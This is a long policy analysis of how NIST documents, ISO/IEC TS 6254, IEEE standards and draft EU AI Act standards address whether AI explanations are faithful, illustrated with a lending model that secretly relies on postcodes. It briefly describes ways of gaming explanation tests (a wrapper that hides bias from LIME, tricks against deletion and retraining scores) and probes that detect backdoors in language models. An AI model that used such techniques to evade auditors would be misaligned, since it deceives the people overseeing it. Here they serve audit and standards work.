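NIST's main document on explanations is NISTIR 8312, the September 2021 report by Phillips and colleagues. They proposed four principles for AI systems that are meant to be explainable:

- The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (explanation).
- The intended audience can understand them (meaningful).
- They correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process (explanation accuracy).
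- The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough (knowledge limits). A bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird.

Suppose again that a bank's software gives "debt too high for this income" as the reason for a decision that really depended on the postcode. The software satisfies the first two principles, because it gives a reason and the loan officer understands it. The reason fails only the principle of explanation accuracy, which is therefore NIST's version of faithfulness. This principle may also include completeness, because Phillips and colleagues compare it to Adrian Weller's account of a faithful explanation, which conveys a true understanding without hiding important details.

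The principle is too loose to serve as a requirement. An explanation may reflect the reason for the output "and/or" the system's process, and Phillips and colleagues define "process" to include design, documentation and information about the data. On a literal reading, a bank could comply by truthfully describing how it built the model, without telling any rejected applicant the real reason.

NIST also treats a lack of detail as a possible lack of accuracy. For example, the alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" might score poorly on some accuracy metrics because it leaves out why forecasters issued the warning. But leaving something out is different from getting it wrong. If a model refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode, "the model relied on your postcode" would be brief and true, while "your debt is too high" would be just as brief but false. An auditor needs a metric that distinguishes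 the two.

Phillips and colleagues did not offer a test method for explanations. They wrote that standard measures existed for the accuracy of a system's decisions, but that researchers were still developing metrics for the accuracy of explanations. They thought these metrics might not be "universal or absolute" and allowed for different metrics for different audiences.

### The tests that NIST reviewed

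Section 7.2 of their report surveys the tests available in 2021. In one approach, an evaluator treats an explanation as a simple model and checks how often it predicts the real system's output. Another uses people's judgement and sanity checks. In a third, the evaluator changes the input according to the explanation and measures how the output changes. The survey includes the randomisation check by Adebayo and colleagues and the retraining test by Hooker and colleagues. It also covers counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan with £3,000 less debt", which researchers had tested by measuring how far the altered input was from the original.

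The survey describes what each group of researchers did, but it doesn't recommend a test, set a pass mark or specify a procedure that two laboratories could follow. Elsewhere, Phillips and colleagues give reasons for doubting some of the tests. They cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani showing that an explanation can mimic a system's predictions and still mislead people about how the system works. They also describe a wrapper, built by Slack and colleagues, that leaves a model's decisions on real data unchanged but alters its behaviour on the slightly modified inputs that LIME uses. A biased lender could use such a wrapper to hide its bias from LIME. NIST warned about this kind of cheating two years before Hsia and colleagues used a similar trick against deletion scores.

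Almost all of these tests are for feature attributions or for simple models that imitate a complex one. The report describes one method for interpreting a network's internal state, TCAV, which uses human concepts such as colour, but the section on accuracy has no test for it. Most of the work on circuits and sparse autoencoders came after the report.

A bank could avoid much of the problem by using a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree, because the model is then its own explanation. Phillips and colleagues report Cynthia Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions should use such models unless someone can show that none is as accurate as an opaque model. They also cite researchers who believe that readable models are usually less accurate. Readable models do not help an auditor whose bank has already deployed a language model.

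Phillips and colleagues also consider human experts as a baseline and conclude that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable. This could help regulators decide what to expect of a machine, but it does not give them a passing score, because nobody can inspect a loan officer's reasoning to count the errors, and a hidden bias in a bank's model can affect every applicant.

### Explainable and interpretable

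NIST distinguishes "explainability" from "interpretability", and uses neither term the way researchers who study circuits do. The distinction comes from NISTIR 8367, David Broniatowski's April 2021 report for NIST on the psychology of both. Phillips and colleagues summarise his argument that the two are separate requirements and that a system's output should suit the type of user. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk that October, NIST (2021) called a model explainable if people can easily understand how it operates, and interpretable if they can use its output to make a meaningful decision.

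The taxonomy places both under "how AI systems are perceived", separate from properties such as accuracy, which evaluators measure with error rates. Perception is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A clear but false explanation could make a lending model seem easy to understand and help a loan officer reach a decision.

NIST kept the pairing in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use. The framework lists "explainable and interpretable" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI. Explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability concerns what its output means in the context of its intended use. Under Measure 2.9, an organisation should explain, validate and document its model, and interpret the output in context.

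Measure 2.9 sets no metric or threshold and leaves the choice of method to the organisation. A bank could run SHAP, file the scores with a description of the model and report that it had addressed Measure 2.9. An auditor could check that the file exists, but would have no NIST test for whether the scores are accurate. The wording is broad enough to include circuits or sparse autoencoders, but the measure sets no metric or threshold for those either.

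### The catalogue of metrics

On its explainability web page, *AI Research* (2020), NIST said it aimed to develop measurement methods for explainable AI and, eventually, "a metrologist's guide to AI systems". The page now carries a notice that NIST no longer updates it.

The nearest thing to a set of measurement methods is NIST's AI Metrology Center, an online catalogue of metrics, benchmarks and software. NIST states that a listing is not an endorsement or validation, or a judgement that a metric suits any particular purpose. Fifteen of the entries are for evaluating interpretability and explanations:

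| What the metric measures | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity of a set of rules or scores | 6 | Number of clauses in each rule |
| Stability when the input changes slightly | 2 | Maximum sensitivity |
| Similarity between two explanations | 2 | Structural similarity index |
| Share of the features a known model uses that the explanation finds | 2 | Feature recall |
| Match between predicted and actual changes in output | 1 | Infidelity |
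| Distance between an input and its counterfactual | 1 | Median absolute deviation |
| Whether the highlighted features seem relevant | 1 | Sanity check success |

Infidelity and the two recall metrics test faithfulness most directly. To calculate infidelity, an evaluator makes many changes $I$ to an input $x$. If $f$ is the model and $\phi$ is the list of attribution scores, the measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019 is

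$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top \phi - \big(f(x) - f(x-I)\big)\right)^2\right].$$

The term $I^\top\phi$ is the change in output that the scores predict, and the rest is the actual change. The result is zero for a perfect explanation.

Suppose the explanation of a refused loan predicts that halving the debt would raise the chance of approval by 0.30 and that changing the postcode would have no effect. In fact, halving the debt has no effect and changing the postcode raises the chance by 0.30. The two errors are 0.30 in opposite directions, so the average squared error is 0.09. But the catalogue's one-line definition of infidelity is an "expected difference", without the square, so the errors cancel and this false explanation gets a perfect score of zero. The entry also doesn't specify which changes to make, and an evaluator who varied only the applicant's income would miss the postcode's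 effect. A usable test method would have to specify both the formula and the changes to test.

Feature recall does not penalize an explanation for naming fields the model did not use. If a model uses two of ten fields, an explanation that names all ten has a recall of 100%. The evaluator therefore has to measure precision as well or limit how many fields an explanation may name. None of the fifteen entries measures precision.

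The oddest entry is "sanity check success", which NIST describes as checking whether the highlighted features are logically relevant, for example whether they belong to the foreground of a picture or the background. This tests plausibility, yet one of the entry's references is the paper by Adebayo and colleagues, whose randomisation check does not. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate explanation would highlight the water and fail NIST's check, while one that falsely highlighted the boat would pass.

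None of the fifteen entries has a threshold. The catalogue does give one for demographic parity, a fairness metric that compares how often two groups get a favourable outcome. A common threshold is a ratio of 0.8, so a lender that approves 50% of one group should approve at least 40% of the other. US employment regulators adopted this "four-fifths rule" in 1978 as a rule of thumb. Regulators can therefore set a threshold without scientific proof that the number is right, though it helped that everyone could agree on how to count the people each employer hired.

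The catalogue has no entry for evaluating circuits, sparse autoencoders or probes. Researchers could propose entries, since NIST accepts submissions from the public and estimates that each takes about half an hour. Reviewers discuss each submission openly. Listing the metrics would make them easier to find but would not validate them.

### Frameworks without methods

NIST's newer documents on testing mostly help organisations to design their own evaluations. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft numbered NIST AI 200-2, takes its name from test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation works through four stages to build an assessment from "events" and "tools", which produce data on whatever it wants to measure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with one-size-fits-all tests. (ANSI, the American National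 Standards Institute, coordinates voluntary standards in the US.)

NIST's announcement of the draft does not mention interpretability. The framework is flexible enough that a bank could presumably use a sparse autoencoder, but the bank would have to find its own evidence that the tool works.

NIST is also writing "Zero Drafts", preliminary standards that it plans to hand over to standards organisations to develop formally. It released one in July 2026 on what developers should publish about their models and datasets. The other, on testing, was still an outline that summer. NIST intends it as an overarching framework that fits with ISO/IEC's standards on AI testing, and has decided that it will not focus on specific methods. Neither draft is therefore meant to provide a test of a circuit or a feature. NIST's published list of other candidate topics includes metrics for labelling synthetic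 content but nothing on interpretability.

Document numbers are worth checking with NIST because vendors' websites sometimes misdescribe the documents. For example, NIST IR 8596 is a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), not a standard for interpretability.

NIST's most direct discussion of model internals is in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, 2026). For the report, Rao, Keller and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They list the lack of direct visibility into a model's properties, including its reasoning, as a gap. They cite a "growing consensus" that rigorous evaluation requires access to a model's internals, and extend this to models already in use.

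Access alone would not be enough, because Rao and colleagues also found a lack of trusted standards for monitoring tools. One participant asked whether any commercial tools were available and added, "Has anyone assessed them?" The report documents such problems and leaves the solutions to later work, so it has no procedure for interpreting a model's internals or checking someone else's interpretation.

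### The Center and the AI Action Plan

The report on monitoring came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that deals most closely with AI developers. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center makes voluntary agreements with companies and evaluates AI capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

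NIST's description of the Center's tasks doesn't mention interpretability, but interpretability could help with one of them, which is to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in foreign AI systems. A backdoor may stay inactive through thousands of ordinary tests, but probes can sometimes detect its trigger, as they did in the model trained to write insecure code. The Center has assessed open-weight Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, whose internals anyone can examine.

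The White House gave interpretability more prominence in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness. The defence research agency DARPA was to lead it in collaboration with the Center and the National Science Foundation. This was one of many assignments for NIST, which counts over 25 actions in the plan that name it directly (NIST, 2026).

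NIST's public record shows little sign of a result so far. In late 2026, its list of AI news included draft practices for measuring how much AI improves people's performance, advice on handling incidents during training, assessments of several models, and a testbed with sequestered data, but nothing about interpretability. DARPA may have made progress that NIST has not reported, but auditors do not yet have a test method from the programme that they can use.

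### Neglect or caution

There is some evidence that NIST has neglected this work. It stated years ago that it aimed to develop measurement methods, and it has stopped updating the page where it said so. The newest reference for any of the fifteen explanation metrics in its catalogue is from 2020, while entries on language models and security cite papers from 2025 and 2026. The delay matters more as models improve. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* warns that interpretability lags behind AI's capabilities and cites companies' projections that reliably understanding models' internals could take five to ten years.

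The case for caution is stronger for pass marks. If NIST had turned the retraining test from its 2021 survey into a standard, Song and colleagues' results two years later would have shown companies how to raise their scores by blurring their saliency maps. A standard for circuits would have a similar problem, because NIST would have to specify the type of ablation without good evidence for any choice. For its Zero Drafts, NIST looks for topics that have a "science-backed body of work" and are mature enough to standardise, and interpretability metrics don't meet that condition.

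However, NIST has not publicly said that it left interpretability out because the field is immature, and immaturity would not explain the lack of groundwork. NIST can compare products without setting a pass mark. It could keep a private collection of models with known circuits or planted behaviours, include some clean models, and run developers' interpretability tools on them under fixed conditions. Developers could not tune their tools to these models as they can to the public ones in AuditBench and *Pando*, and results on the clean models would give a first estimate of each tool's false-alarm rate.

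Such a collection would share the weaknesses of existing benchmarks. Readers could also trust the scores too much because they came from NIST, and a vendor might advertise a good result on 50 artificial models as proof that its tool works on a bank's real model. NIST would have to publish the limits of the test alongside the scores. Auditors would still have results from a neutral tester, which they currently lack.

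## The ISO/IEC specification on explainability

In September 2025, ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on the explainability and interpretability of machine-learning models and AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). It contains definitions that a regulator or a contract could cite, and a long catalogue of methods. It is less useful to an auditor checking whether an explanation is true, partly because of how it defines "explanation".

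### Who wrote it and what rank it has

The specification comes from a working group on trustworthiness in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. The project was registered in February 2021 and reached the draft stage in June 2023, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC CD TS 6254*. SC 42 reported that the group needed a nine-month extension in 2024. The subcommittee had already touched on explainability in TR 24028, a 2020 technical report. According to *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), that report surveyed explanation methods and evaluations, and treated explainability as a way to reduce an AI system's vulnerabilities.

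The overarching goal of explainability changed from "improve" the trustworthiness of AI systems in the original proposal to "evaluate" it in the published introduction. The drafters also want to help organisations comply with regulations. The shift to evaluation makes the truth of an explanation more important, because anyone who evaluates a lending model by a false explanation may approve a model they should have rejected.

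TS 6254 is a technical specification, which has less authority than a full International Standard. *Extraction Of Technical Information From Normative Documents Using Automated Methods* (2018) explains that ISO also uses technical specifications where it expects agreement on a full standard later. The German standards body DIN accordingly lists TS 6254 as a "pre-standard". The US committee INCITS (2026) has adopted it without changes, so it has an American number but no extra requirements.

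These are its main parts:

| Part | Subject | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 3 | Thirty defined terms | 1–5 |
| Clause 6 | What users, developers, auditors and others want from explanations | 6–9 |
| Clause 7 | Explainability at each stage of a system's life, from inception to retirement | 9–15 |
| Clause 8 | A taxonomy of the properties of explanations and methods | 15–23 |
| Clause 9 | A catalogue of methods | 23–47 |
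| Annexes A–C | Scope, properties of particular methods, and limitations | 48–64 |

The specification takes its roles and life cycle from ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's general vocabulary for AI. It uses "explainability" to cover interpretability as well, whereas NIST distinguishes the two.

### Rationales and justifications

Under the specification, an explanation expresses either a rationale or a justification in a way people can understand. A rationale for a decision identifies one or more causes that affected the system's decision process. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision over the alternatives, "without assumption on the set of causes that have affected the decision process".

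Suppose a bank's written policy limits debts to 40% of income, and an applicant's debts come to 45%. The lending model refuses the loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the bank writes, "Your debts exceed 40% of your income." This is true, easy to understand, and would be sufficient reason for a lender to refuse. It therefore qualifies as a justification, and so as an explanation. But it is unfaithful, because halving the debts on the form would not change the model's decision, while changing the postcode would.

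The definition leaves open whether the information has to be sufficient for a reasonable lender or for the model itself. On the second, stricter reading, the bank's letter fails, because this model approves people with the same debts but a different postcode. The phrase about making no assumption on the actual causes favours the looser reading, which a bank would presumably choose.

A word for justifications is useful. A reader can check an AI system's mathematical proof without knowing how the system found it, and a doctor may care more about whether the evidence supports a diagnosis than about how the software arrived at it. But someone who suspects discrimination needs the rationale. The rationale is also necessary for finding the causes of an incorrect decision and for making sure that a decision "was taken for the right reasons", which are two of the three objectives the specification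 gives as examples. The third is to strengthen confidence in the system, and a justification can do that even when the confidence is misplaced.

Even a rationale may leave out the most important cause, because it has to identify only "one or more" causes. If income had a small effect on the refusal and postcode had a large one, a letter that mentions only income still expresses a rationale.

An auditor can make some use of the distinction between rationales and justifications. A contract could require the supplier to label every explanation as one or the other and to provide evidence for each rationale. The auditor would have to find a test for that evidence outside the specification.

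### Behavioural accuracy

The specification's thirty defined terms include neither "faithfulness" nor "completeness". The closest is "behavioural accuracy", which is how adequately the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. It compares only outcomes, unlike NIST's "explanation accuracy", which concerns whether an explanation correctly reflects the reason for an output.

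By definition, a justification for a single decision is sufficient for that decision, so it matches the system's output whatever the system's actual reason was.

The comparison is more informative over many decisions, but a false explanation can still match most of them. Suppose a model refused all 200 applications from one district and approved the other 800. Of the 200 people it refused, 190 had debts over the bank's limit, as did 10 of the people it approved. The bank explains that the model refuses anyone over the limit. This rule matches the model's decisions on 190 refusals and 790 approvals, or 98% of the applications, even though the model never used the debts.

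An evaluator could show that the bank's rule doesn't match the model by taking the 190 refused applications with high debts and changing only the postcode. The model would approve all of them, while the rule would still refuse them. The definition allows this test but doesn't require it. It also doesn't specify a formula, so the share of matching outcomes is only one way to calculate the score.

The specification also defines "simulatability" as people's ability to apply the given criteria in their heads and get the output. The bank's false rule would do well on this too, since anyone can compare a debt with a limit.

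### Explanations for customers

Clause 6 describes how the best explanation depends on who receives it. A developer can change the system and needs to know how it works inside, which a loan applicant may find incomprehensible. For the applicant, the clause suggests emphasising things that a person can understand and control. According to the clause, such an explanation "can optimize for comprehension" and control, even if this makes it somewhat less faithful to the system's inner workings.

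The passage may be less permissive than it sounds. The drafters have in mind a system in which several parts of the input influence the output, and an explanation that selects those the applicant can control. If debt and postcode both affected the decision, telling the applicant to reduce the debt is true and useful. ISO's drafting rules also use "can" for possibility and "may" for permission.

Even so, an explanation restricted to what the applicant controls will tend to omit inputs that could reveal discrimination, which the applicant might want to challenge. Nobody can change their race, and moving house is harder than paying off debts. A bank could cite the passage in its defence, so an auditor should also ask for the full list of influences.

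Auditors have their own entry in clause 6, but it can't go into much detail, since its heading shares a page with eight others.

### The clauses on evaluation and completeness

ISO sells the specification for 204 Swiss francs, and the free preview ends within clause 6. Only the headings and page numbers are public for the two clauses that matter most to an auditor.

Clause 7.4.2, "Evaluation of the explainability component", is part of the life cycle's verification and validation stage. In ISO/IEC's contents list, it starts on page 11 and the next clause starts on page 13. Two or three pages are enough to describe several kinds of evaluation, but hardly enough for a procedure that two laboratories could follow for each of the many methods in the catalogue. A pass mark would also be surprising, because the document's stated scope is to describe approaches and provide guidance.

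Clause 8.2.5, "Completeness", comes under "Properties of explanation needs", alongside the audience's expertise and the depth of the explanation. The clause starts on page 17, and the next one starts on page 18. Its placement suggests that the specification treats completeness as something audiences want in different amounts, rather than as a score like Wang and colleagues' incompleteness score for circuits.

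The limitations in Annex C of a March 2025 ISO/IEC draft mostly concern people. The headings cover confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion, security and privacy, and information overload. These are real dangers, and a plausible but false explanation is a clear case of excessive persuasion. But no heading mentions methods that disagree with each other or explanations that change with the random seed.

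### Circuits and sparse autoencoders in the catalogue

The specification's definitions are broad enough to cover circuits. It counts any explanation that comes from analysing a trained model as "post hoc", and it allows a cause to be a step in the decision process. It also separates two kinds of "black box": a closed box, which gives outside users only its outputs, and an opaque box, which has no intelligible decision process even if outsiders can examine its contents, because millions of parameters are not usually intelligible. An open-weight language model is opaque but not closed, so an auditor can look for circuits in it.

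The specification's catalogue seems to have little on circuits, sparse autoencoders or probes, and none of its headings mentions them. Its five main groups are empirical analysis, post hoc methods, inherently interpretable components, methods that depend on the architecture or task, and explanations of data. One heading covers ablation, but it is listed beside error analysis and fine-grained evaluation, so it may refer to removing part of a system to see how performance changes, without any claim about a circuit.

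The specification probably does not cover sparse autoencoders. The project had reached its draft stage by June 2023, before most of the work on sparse autoencoders in language models. The list of abbreviations has none for them either, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits SHAP and LIME, which a catalogue of post hoc methods would be unlikely to leave out. The drafters describe their list of methods as non-exhaustive, so a bank could use a sparse autoencoder without contradicting the specification, but it would have to look elsewhere for evidence that the features are real.

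### Standards that an organisation can be certified against

One online shop displays a "Get Certified" advertisement next to TS 6254, but organizations can't be certified against the document because it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

SC 42 does have a standard for certification, ISO/IEC 42001, which *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) calls the world's first management system standard for AI. Its companion, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations. The committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2026) lists both 42006 and TS 6254 among its recent publications, but only 42006 supports a certificate. That certificate covers an organisation's procedures, not whether the reasons it gives applicants are true.

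Car makers face a firmer demand for explainability. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, 2026) examines four safety publications for road vehicles and machine learning. One, ISO/PAS 8800, treats explainability as a safety-related property, links a causal model to the required safety analysis, and lists counterfactual analysis among its techniques. But such standards describe the outcome, not the method, and Priyadershi had to use judgement to turn their clauses into testable criteria.

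SC 42's newer projects on testing do not obviously fill the gap. In July 2025 the group behind TS 6254 began revising TS 25058, which covers measures of an AI system's quality. A measure of explanations would fit there, but the public ISO/IEC abstract doesn't mention one. TS 42119-2 is an overview of techniques for testing AI systems. In April 2026 Singapore proposed a further part, 42119-8, for generative AI. Indiplomacy (2026) reports that it focuses on benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. These tests could show that a model treats two districts differently, but they would not check an explanation of why.

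### The IEEE standards

IEEE, the engineers' association that also publishes standards, has come closer to setting a pass mark. IEEE 7001, which IEEE (2022) lists as active, sets out testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, including software such as loan recommenders. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who helped write the draft, explained it in *IEEE P7001*. The draft has a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

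For a robot's users, level 1 is a manual, level 2 is an interactive simulation, and level 3 is a "why did you just do that?" function. At level 4, the robot can answer questions about what it would do in other situations. Level 5 is undefined. The assessor checks whether the required property is demonstrably present. A lender's software with an equivalent "why" button would seem to pass at level 3, even if the button always gave the answer "debt too high".

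The draft's definition of transparency would rule this out, because it requires the information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the decision. That requirement is stricter than TS 6254's definition of a justification. But an assessor would need a way to check whether the button's answers are honest, and Winfield and colleagues describe no test for that. They acknowledge that some of the higher levels depend on techniques that were not yet mature enough to use.

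A system can comply with the P7001 draft by reaching level 1 for a single group, so a manual may be enough. Winfield and colleagues warn that saying only that a system is "compliant with P7001" would be misleading, and they want assessors to report a level for each group.

IEEE 2894 is a guide to the architecture of explainable AI. In its summary, IEEE (2024) promises "measurable solutions" for evaluating explainability, but the examples it lists are availability, resilience, accuracy, safety, security and privacy. These are mostly properties of the AI system, so a lending model can have all of them even if the explanations given for its decisions are false.

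The most ambitious project is P2976, which would set mandatory requirements for calling an AI method or system partially or fully explainable. In the original authorisation, IEEE's *Standard for XAI* (2021), the working group planned a first ballot for January 2024. In October 2025, an IEEE committee recommended extending the project to the end of 2027 (IEEE SA, *New Standards Committee (NesCom) Recommendations*, 2025). The project's new title is IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), and its scope no longer includes a machine-readable format for the requirements.

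Unlike TS 6254, a finished P2976 would give assessors a requirement to apply. But it would classify whole methods and systems, and research on attribution and circuits suggests that an explanation's faithfulness depends on the particular model, inputs and settings. If so, a bank could use a "fully explainable" method and still give an applicant the wrong reason for its decision.

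## European standards under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, unlike NIST's frameworks and the ISO/IEC specification on explainability. It sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under the Act, a software company that sells a lending model to a bank is the provider, and the bank is the deployer. Both have duties that involve explaining the model's output, but the Act contains no measure of whether an explanation is true. It leaves technical detail to European standards, most of which are still drafts.

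### The Act's provisions on explanation

The Act's list of definitions does not include transparency, interpretability or explainability, so their meaning depends on the wording of each provision. The wording discussed here is from 2024. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) shows the current text with the changes marked.

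Article 13 concerns what the provider gives the deployer. Its main requirement is that a system be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", as quoted in *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) from VDE, the German association of electrical engineers. A bank can often interpret and use a credit score without knowing anything about the model's internals. If the model gives an applicant 620 points, the bank may only need to know that 5% of past borrowers with that score failed to repay.

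Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to be complete and correct. A provider that wrote "the model ignores postcodes" would break this rule if the model relied on them. But the instructions describe the system in general, so they don't have to explain why it refused a particular person. They must cover the system's ability to supply information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", and a provider could argue that this requirement does not apply to a system with no such feature.

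Under Article 14(4)(c), on human oversight, the people who supervise a system must be able "to correctly interpret" its output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available. The word "correctly" makes this the most demanding of the provisions. A loan officer who reads "debt too high" as the reason for a decision that depended on the postcode has not interpreted the output correctly. However, the Act mentions tools only as an example, and an available tool may not have been tested.

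Article 86 gives a refused loan applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the bank of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The bank might reply that its software scored the application below the cut-off of 650 and a loan officer confirmed the refusal. This could all be true without revealing that the applicant's postcode lowered the score. According to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages that precede the articles), the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. An applicant who suspects discrimination can do little with a score and a cut-off, so the recital supports a broader duty to explain.

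Annex IV lists the technical documentation a provider must prepare. Point 2(b) includes the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices, what the system optimises for, and the "relevance of the different parameters". An engineer might take "parameters" to mean a model's weights, although the drafters may have meant the factors the system uses. A provider could supply SHAP scores, or a circuit statement of the kind Mahale found to vary between analyses. It could also describe the architecture and training objective without interpreting the trained model.

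Point 2(e) requires the provider to assess which technical measures are needed to help deployers interpret the output. That assessment would be a sensible place for evidence that an attribution tool gives true explanations. But a provider could conclude that loan officers need a list of reasons and supply one without checking whether the reasons are true.

### Usable information or an account of the internals

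VDE reads the Act broadly and describes explainability as making a system's internal logic understandable to deployers. Another recital supports this reading by stating that deployers should be able to understand how a high-risk system works. But VDE takes its definition of explainability from an ISO/IEC report on software testing. VDE's list of what Article 13 requires in the instructions covers contact details, capabilities and limitations, planned changes, oversight measures, hardware, maintenance and logging. A provider could supply all of this without interpreting any of the system's weights. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a report by the think tank CERRE, discusses transparency, interpretability and explainability separately before turning to the Act's requirements.

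The narrower reading fits Articles 13 and 14 better, because they concern what a deployer must be able to do with an output, and usable information may be enough for that. This reading still rules out false explanations, since the instructions must be correct and the supervisor must be able to interpret the output correctly. An authority would therefore need a test of faithfulness mainly when a provider chooses to supply reasons. This gives cautious providers an incentive to supply fewer reasons.

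The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted a similar right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Its February 2025 ruling concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

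An auditor can check that kind of explanation by changing only the postcode and running the model again, which doesn't require circuit analysis or a sparse autoencoder. The ruling may also matter more to some loan applicants than Article 86, which applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation.

### How a standard gives a presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request to two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and national standards bodies then comment and vote on them in a public enquiry. After a standard is published, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

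A provider who follows the cited standard has the presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. Suppose the Commission cited a transparency standard that required providers to give reasons for a model's decisions but not to test those reasons. An authority that doubted a lending model's reasons would have to show that they were false, without an agreed method for doing so.

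According to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, high-risk systems that conform to a cited standard are presumed to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, but only as far as the standard covers them. Each cited standard will have an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements. An auditor should read this annex first, because it shows whether a clause on interpreting outputs counts towards Article 14(4)(c). The presumption doesn't extend to Article 86, so a bank can't use the provider's compliance with a transparency standard as proof that it gave an applicant a proper explanation.

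The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including transparency, human oversight and accuracy. In its original request of May 2023, it asked for tools and metrics, where justified, to measure systems' accuracy against defined levels. For transparency, it asked for design solutions that help users understand the output, and for instructions suited to different kinds of users. It did not request a metric for whether an explanation is true, so JTC 21 could fulfil the request without producing one.

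### Where the drafts stand

JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026 and was working on 35 more, according to Luxembourg's quality portal in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Most of these would not give a presumption of conformity. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. These are the documents most relevant to explanations and testing:

| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
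|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Published; cited in the Official Journal on 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft; sent to public enquiry in May |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft; sent to public enquiry in May |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft; German enquiry closed on 7 October |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | Draft |
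| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft; opened for comment in October |

EN 18286 is the only standard that currently gives a presumption of conformity. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its legal effect to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a provider's quality management system. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it therefore covers how a provider organises its work and does not address whether its model's explanations are accurate.

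The transparency draft, prEN 18229-2, would be the most natural place for a test of explanations. Its scope, as published in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for transparency in any sector. Neither that scope nor VDE's description of the draft mentions a metric, test or threshold for explanations. This is only weak evidence about the full text, because the logging draft has an equally general scope yet contains specific requirements that depend on the harm a system might cause.

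The transparency material in these drafts has moved twice, which can make older commentary confusing. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, places it in Part 1 with logging and human oversight. In March 2026, the Serbian standards institute's project page, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), still listed transparency and human oversight together in Part 3. Part 2 now covers only transparency.

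More is public about Part 3, on human oversight. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a clause called "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools", with sections on support and training material for the people who oversee a system. The whole clause takes up about a page. Another section is about testing for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. Such a test could show that loan officers accept wrong decisions, but not whether the reasons they saw were true. No heading mentions a test of the explanations themselves.

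Under Part 1, a record can be complete and still explain very little. The draft text in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability under the Act as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from its logs. An authority must be able to use this account to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For the lending model, the logs might show that the correct version refused an application on Tuesday morning. The system would pass even if that version had always relied on the postcode.

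The provider uses a table of questions about possible harm to decide how much traceability is appropriate. For example, if a harm would be irreversible, the provider has to keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm. Good logs could also help an auditor test an explanation by rerunning an old loan application with a different postcode. That requires the original application data, and the draft's only heading about input data is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. An auditor should therefore check whether the lending model's provider or the bank using it keeps the inputs.

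prEN 18281, "Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems", appears from its title to cover accuracy rather than explanations. EN ISO/IEC 12792, which became a European standard in November 2025, is more relevant to explanations. According to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), it describes the kinds of information about an AI system that matter to different people. A provider could use it to decide what to disclose, but would need another method to check that the disclosed reasons are true.

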